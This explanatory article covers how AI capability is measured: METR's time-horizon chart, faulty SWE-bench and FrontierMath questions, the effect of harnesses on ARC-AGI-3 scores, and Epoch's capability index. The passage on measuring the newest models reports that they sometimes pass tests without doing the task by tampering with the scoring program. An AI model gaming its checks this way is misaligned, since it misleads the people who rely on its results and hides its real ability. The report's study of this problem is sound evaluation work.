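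A further experiment tested whether people learn better from repeated results. Participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. People succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best plan was to use the AI only for the hard problems. After this feedback, 34% of participants still decided to use the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a person, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal black box. The two groups had only 59 and 58 participants, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

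Dreyfuss and Raux also tested the effect outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed current and expecting parents some of its real mistakes. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were equally useless but stranger, such as recommending baby food instead. Of the 451 parents who saw the more human mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the 454 who saw the stranger ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. Later, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, but those are only about 15 and 6 people.

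The same habit could therefore make people trust AI too little after seeing it fail the car-wash question, and too much after reading that it solved a hard mathematical problem. ChatGPT 3.5 is old, and the habit will mislead users of a newer model less if the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for that model. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a related error with the more recent GPT-4o. Participants predicted which choices it would make on behalf of a human user, and their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. This result supports the idea that people expect AI to resemble them, but the study didn't test how their trust changes after a mistake.

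### A better way to test AI yourself

People still have reason to test AI themselves. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, argues in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* that there are few good benchmarks for things like writing or business advice, and that even leading models differ considerably from one task to another. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks itself, calls them a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Mollick thinks informal tests are enough for individuals who want a feel for a model, but he admits that they rely on feelings instead of measurements. A few precautions make these tests much more informative.

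The best tasks for testing AI come from your own work and have answers you already know, such as a calculation you have checked or a contract whose errors you have found, so you can recognise a mistake even when it sounds right. It helps to write down beforehand what would count as a success, and to include both tasks that seem easy and tasks that seem hard, since your sense of difficulty may not apply to AI. The company newsletter Every suggests building such a test from the corrections you have already given to AI. A colleague can remove the models' names before you mark the answers, so that you don't favour the one you expect to win.

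You can best find out what AI can do by using the strongest model available to you, with reasoning switched on and any tools the job needs. It helps to record the model, the settings and the date. If you only want to know whether to rely on a free chatbot at work, it makes more sense to test that chatbot.

Each task needs several tries, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Mollick asked several models ten times each to rate his idea for a company that delivers guacamole by drone. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but ratings varied widely between models. He couldn't have known this from asking each model once.

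Even ten successes in a row prove little, as Grok 4's later failure on the car-wash question showed. If a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, and the tries are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 26%. So after ten tries without a failure, a true failure rate of up to about 26% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The same calculation for other numbers of tries gives:

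| Tries without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

A single failure in ten tries raises the upper limit on the model's plausible failure rate from 26% to about 39%. A model that fails a quarter of the time may be adequate for brainstorming, but it is dangerous for checking the dose of a medicine. The calculation applies only to the kind of task tested. Ten tries at one question measure how reliably the model answers that question, while ten different questions from the same kind of work better predict how it will do on the next one.

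Comparing two models is even harder. If both succeed 70% of the time and a user tries each on ten tasks, their scores will differ by at least two about 46% of the time by chance. A score of eight against six is therefore very little reason to prefer the first model.

You can measure whether AI saves you time by copying METR's method on a small scale. This means listing the tasks first, tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one, and timing all of them, including the checking and correcting. Leaving out tasks you would hate to do by hand would repeat the problem of the second trial. Even with 246 tasks, METR's interval ran from 2% to 39%, so 20 tasks will reveal only a very large effect.

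Finally, users need to record the date of each result, because a new model can make it outdated. Mollick, whom Willison quotes, recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of things AI can't quite do yet and trying them again whenever a new model comes out. Retrying past successes is also worthwhile, since a new model can fail at something an earlier one got right.

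## METR's chart of how long a task AI can complete

Informal tests can show how well a model does one person's work, but they are little use for comparing models released years apart. Ordinary benchmarks also struggle with this. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark had both questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and questions hard enough for a model that writes complex programs. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so tasks that take seconds and tasks that take a whole day fit on the same scale. Its chart shows each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated success rate.

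The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. People have used the chart to argue that human-level AI or catastrophe is close, but it measures neither. MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

### How METR makes the chart

METR starts with a set of tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a certain kind of program, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a financial testing program run 30 times faster takes about eight hours. A computer can mark all of the tasks.

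METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours instead of two and a half. The tasks are hard for people too, who succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, excluding the very short tasks. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

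Next, each model attempts every task several times inside a harness. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure, then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and METR fits *h* and *β* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. How steeply success falls for longer tasks depends on *β*. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, where *p* is 80%.

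Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as from eight hours to 16. A straight line on this chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

### An example with Claude Opus 4.5

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole curve.

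The calculation uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 4 at 80% success and 1 at 50%, and their natural logarithms (the log-odds) are about 1.39 and 0. A task of 4 hours 49 minutes is 10.7 times as long as one of 27 minutes, which is about 3.4 doublings. Each doubling therefore lowers the log-odds by 1.39 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.4, which means the model's odds of success fall by about a third.

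An eight-hour task is about 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. The log-odds are therefore about −0.3, which is a success rate of about 43%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Implied success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
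| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

A model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of nearly five hours completes about seven in eight of the tasks that take ten minutes and about a third of those that take two working days.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether models fail more often at longer tasks because they have the same chance of going wrong in each minute. If that were the whole explanation, every model's 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it is almost 11 times. These ratios are probably higher than 3.1 because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

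METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again after a failure therefore often won't help.

### How fast the horizon is growing

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days over this period, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's later estimates range from about three months to over six:

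| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2019, METR's update of January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, same update | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, same update | 89 days | 17 times |

These estimates differ mainly because they start at different dates. METR also added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones in January 2026, but this didn't change the long-run trend. Combining the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 gave the same 196 days as the old tasks alone (METR, 2026).

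Growth seems to have been faster since 2024, but the 89-day figure is based on fewer models and a short period. That period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which may have given a boost that won't be repeated. Later estimates are mostly around four months. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, which is close to the January estimate for models since 2023.

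In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction has little effect on the trend. Even if the newest model's horizon fell by the full 20% and the horizon at the start of 2024 didn't change, a doubling time of 89 days over two years would rise only to about 93 days.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with its original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes with the new ones. Kwa and colleagues expected this kind of problem. If a set of tasks happens to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate from one model to the next is affected much less.

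*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached the same conclusion by reanalysing METR's data. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even if it comes from only a few people, and ignores people's failed attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish, and including such attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

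ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's figures suggest, and the chart would understate both the time horizons of newer models and how fast horizons are growing.

### What the horizon doesn't mean

A five-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take to do a task. Perhaps the most common mistake is to think it means a model can work on its own for five hours. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model that runs all night doesn't necessarily have a long horizon. METR would count solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share the work. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like fixing a complicated system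 in which each repair reveals a new problem.

METR also compares AI with people who are new to the project. They are skilled professionals, but they start each task with little background, like a freelancer on the first day. Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. At that ratio, a task at Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon might take an experienced maintainer 16 minutes to an hour.

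The horizon also doesn't measure how well AI does other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, using less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a horizon of hours in programming could have one of minutes or seconds elsewhere.

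Even in software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and they don't require working with anyone else. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the tasks are so unrealistic, and METR's sample of people so small and biased, that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. To find out how much the realism of the tasks matters, Kwa and colleagues had already rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond the tidiest tasks, though a computer had to be able to mark even the messiest ones.

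### Is 50% success good enough?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to METR's choice of a 50% success rate. Few people would employ an accountant who got half of the accounts wrong. At an 80% success rate, the tasks AI can complete are much shorter.

METR replies that the choice of success rate barely affects the trend. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, but it can't check this with its current tasks. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

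Extending Claude Opus 4.5's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. This number shouldn't be taken literally, because the curve was fitted to tasks of all lengths and faulty tasks would distort the high-success end most. But it shows that a five-hour horizon is a poor guide to whether someone could rely on the model without checking its work.

Marcus is therefore right that the headline figure is a poor guide to reliability. METR's use of 50% to compare models is still reasonable, because a limited number of tasks can locate that point on the curve more precisely than any other. A model that succeeds half the time can also be very useful if failures are quick to spot, for instance when a programmer needs five minutes to test work that would take a day by hand.

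### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Marcus also objected to using human time to measure difficulty. Similarly, the AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji told MIT Technology Review that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer. Copying out a telephone directory takes a person days, but a computer does it instantly. Many frontier models got the car-wash question wrong, though it takes a person only a few seconds.

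Within METR's set of tasks, though, the time a task takes people predicts fairly well how often AI models succeed at it. Kwa and colleagues found that it explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. The method can't correct for the kinds of task that METR left out, such as spatial puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside this range, METR's assumption was roughly right.

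It is much easier for a model to go from a horizon of three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. Most of that growth was in the easy range, so it probably makes progress in those years look more impressive than it was. This can't explain the growth since then, from 40 minutes to many hours.

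### Where the measurements run out

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. If a model solves many of the hardest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long, but not how long.

METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives two more reasons to doubt the exact number. METR's task set contains far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR more often had to guess how long the long ones take people. Her colleague David Rein wrote, as Lee reports, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

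For Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, METR said only that the horizon was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to the chart in May 2026, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects METR's trend forward, follows METR's rule of excluding models above that limit when fitting the trend. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that horizons kept growing, but it can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down.

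Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. Models sometimes pass the automatic test without doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring program. METR uses software to search for such attempts, and several people then review the suspicious ones. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The lowest estimate counts cheating as failure, and the highest counts it as success. METR did not consider any of the three robust.

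The low figure is more useful to a reader who wants to know what the model can do for an honest user, because a model that cheats on a task hasn't done it. But the model might have been able to do some of those tasks properly if it hadn't cheated, so 11 hours could understate its real ability.

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found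 none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This fits Karpathy's point that AI has improved most on work that a computer can check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them.

### Comparison with work inside AI companies

Companies have also begun to publish success rates for tasks that their own staff give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

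Treating the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours allows a rough comparison with METR's figures. A logistic curve through the October results then gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, far less than the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 eight months earlier.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data like these to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. After allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools, he estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that extrapolations of METR's chart are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

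These factors overstate the problem with the chart itself. Naam compares the companies' results with horizons predicted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not with horizons that METR measured. OpenAI's estimates are also presumably of how long tasks take researchers who know the work well, while METR's are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long in METR's own comparison. Adjusting for this difference could reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to between twofold and sevenfold, and messier tasks may explain much of the rest.

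Naam also claims that real-world performance is improving much more slowly than the chart suggests. The figures appear to support this at an 80% success rate, but not at 50%. The same rough calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, so it doubled roughly every five months between March and October, not much slower than METR's recent trend. Over the same period, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extend the curve far below the two-hour tasks used to draw it, but Naam also found slow growth at 80% between June and October. If growth is slower at 80%, METR's expectation that horizons grow at a similar pace at every success rate may not hold for real research work.

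## What scores on SWE-bench and FrontierMath show

Few companies publish how often AI succeeds at the work their own staff give it. When a new model comes out, most of the evidence of its abilities is a table of benchmark scores. Two of the best-known benchmarks are SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. The best models' scores rose from a few percent to near the maximum in less than three years on SWE-bench and in 14 months on FrontierMath's hardest problems. Audits found many faulty questions in both benchmarks.

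### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source programs and that the developers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. It doesn't see the tests used to grade its change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already passed on the old code, and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

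In 2023, the best model solved about 2% of SWE-bench tasks. Some tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and in 2024 released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the top score on this set was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Part of the rise from 2% therefore comes from the switch to a fairer set of tasks.

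Over the previous six months, the top score had risen only from 74.9%. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool show more information about the code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the task description. One description mentioned a single mathematical bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.

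The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which o3 had struggled with and which were therefore more likely than the rest to be faulty. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set, which is still more than the 5% to 10% Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

OpenAI also found contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the program had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce details of some of the original fixes, sometimes word for word.

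This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores. Overly strict tests also lower scores, so nobody can say with confidence what the models would score on SWE-bench Verified if both problems were fixed.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI. The top score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review put the share at 27.4%, and a review by engineers put it at 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

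A model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. About a quarter of the benchmark's tasks have other faults, and the model must have passed some of those too. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the fix in training, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

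OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, since its models are compared on them, and it released GPT-5.6 Sol the day after it rejected SWE-bench Pro. But the tasks it gave as examples are public, so anyone can check them.

### FrontierMath and its answer key

Contamination is less of a risk for FrontierMath, because mathematicians wrote new problems for it and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Tier 4 is the most difficult group of problems. The model can reason at length and run its own programs before submitting an answer, often a whole number, which a computer checks. The model gets one point for a correct answer and none for anything else.

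The computer doesn't check how the model found the answer. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a contributor who wrote problems for the benchmark says that some answers are much easier to guess than others. For instance, a model might work out a few small cases, notice a pattern and get the right number without being able to prove it. The contributor was surprised by how well OpenAI's o3 models did, and found it hard to say what their scores meant for mathematical ability in the everyday sense.

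In July 2025, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. That score equals 40 of the 41 private problems. The benchmark is now saturated, because a better model could solve only one more problem.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. In Tier 4, it corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. A model that finds the right answer gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to the Epoch posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in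 42% of problems*.

The corrections explain little of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. The best model of July 2025 scored 5% on 50 problems, which is two or three correct answers. If those were all among the 31 problems without errors, the model solved about 8% of those 31.

OpenAI's role is a more serious concern, because it paid for FrontierMath, has exclusive access to some of the problems, and made GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems, so it must also have solved almost all of those that OpenAI couldn't see.

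### What a harness does: ARC-AGI-3

One model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, even if the benchmark has no errors. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

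The main difference between the harnesses is how much the model can remember. With the Standard harness, it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves, and summarises the history when it gets too long. Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
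|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, probably because the model didn't have to work out the game again before every move.

OpenAI had already found this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that summarises its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Both are normally on in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

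ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness better shows what a customer could get from the model. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, since the human players could remember their earlier thinking.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score, and the two models were released less than two months apart.

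### Why scores follow an S-curve

Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because most questions on a benchmark are usually about equally hard. A model well below that level of difficulty can answer only the few easiest questions, so even a large improvement adds little to its score. Once models reach that level, each improvement lets them answer many more questions. Near the top, only a few very hard or faulty questions remain.

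Benchmark designers can stretch the curve by including questions that vary widely in difficulty. But as *A benchmark is a sensor* points out, this leaves few questions at each level, which makes the scores noisier.

The S-curve means that percentage points are a poor measure of progress. A better one is the change in the log-odds of success:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71, from about −3.89 to about −3.18. Going from 10% to 20% raises them by 0.81. The two steps are therefore about equally large in log-odds, although one is two percentage points and the other is ten. In both cases, the model's odds of solving a problem roughly double.

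| Change in score | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 68% | 18 | 0.75 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |
| SWE-bench Verified, six months to February 2026 (74.9% to 80.9%) | 6 | 0.35 |
| SWE-bench Pro, eight months (23.3% to 80.3%) | 57 | 2.60 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026 (5% to 97.6%) | 93 | 6.65 |

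Log-odds are less reliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If GPT-6 Astra had solved 39 of the 41 problems instead of 40, its log-odds would have been 0.72 lower, which is about the same as the difference between scoring 2% and 4%.

Faulty questions distort the log-odds too. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models would have gone from solving 90% of the sound tasks to 97%, a rise of 1.25 in log-odds instead of 0.35. This is an extreme case, since GPT-5.2 did pass some nearly impossible tasks, but it shows how faulty questions can make progress look stalled.

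### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so none can track progress for long. The ECI combines them to track progress for longer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It resembles how examiners compare students who took different exams.

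The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is an S-curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI score), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as models improve. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The log-odds of the expected score are *α*(*C* − *D*), so each additional ECI point raises them by the same amount on a given benchmark.

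Epoch can estimate all these values together from the scores because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, and both it and a harder benchmark have a slope of 0.1. An old model that scores 50% on the easy benchmark has a capability of 130, and a newer model that scores 73% on it has a capability of 140. If the newer model scores 27% on the harder benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must be 150. A third model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark then has a capability of 150, 20 points above the old model, even though the two have no benchmark in common.

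The slopes of real benchmarks vary a lot. Epoch gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Raising a score from 5% to 95% takes about 74 ECI points on WeirdML and 28 on ARC-AGI. At 15 points a year, that is about five years for WeirdML and two for ARC-AGI.

The figure of about 15 points a year comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which puts the pace before April 2024 at about 8. Epoch AI later estimated 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The speed-up is less certain than these numbers suggest, because when Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting speed-ups on made-up data that contained none, it reported one 38% of the time. The steady rise itself doesn't depend on that method.

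The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, because Epoch chose the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Old scores can shift slightly when Epoch adds new results, which is why GPT-6 Astra has 167 in one of its publications and 166 in another. Small differences between leading models mean little. Epoch estimates GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, but each estimate has a 90% interval nearly six points wide.

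A single overall score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies between skills. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. On these benchmarks, a programmer who chose the model with the highest overall score would get the weaker of the two at software engineering.

Another objection concerns the scale itself. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the formula's assumptions determine the size of these steps, much as with IQ scores. This is a good objection to claims that AI has become a certain percentage more capable, but it matters much less for deciding which of two models is better when they are many points apart.

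### From test scores to useful work

These corrections can't show whether a model that does well on a benchmark is useful. For SWE-bench, METR checked this fairly directly in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes to a program). It asked people who maintain some of the programs in SWE-bench whether they would accept changes written by AI. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three programs reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

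Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR allowed for this by having them also judge changes written by people, according to daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. The AI's success rate was still only about half its benchmark score, so a model that scored 60% would have produced an acceptable change about 30% of the time. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem.

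OpenAI found that SWE-bench's tests fail some correct solutions, and METR found that they pass some unacceptable ones. Both findings can be true because a test may require an irrelevant name without checking whether the code is readable.

The AI systems METR tested dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had only one chance, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what AI can do. A rejected change may still be useful if a programmer can repair it quickly.

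Benchmarks outside programming have this problem too. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. The experts found common weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. For instance, a benchmark for "reasoning" may partly measure whether a model has seen similar puzzles or can put its answer in the required format.

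Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even a valid test of an ability may not measure usefulness. A bar exam, for example, tests legal knowledge, but much of a lawyer's work depends on skills that are far harder to test. People also have to build products around a model and change how they work before it helps them much. A model can therefore improve quickly while its effect on an industry grows slowly.

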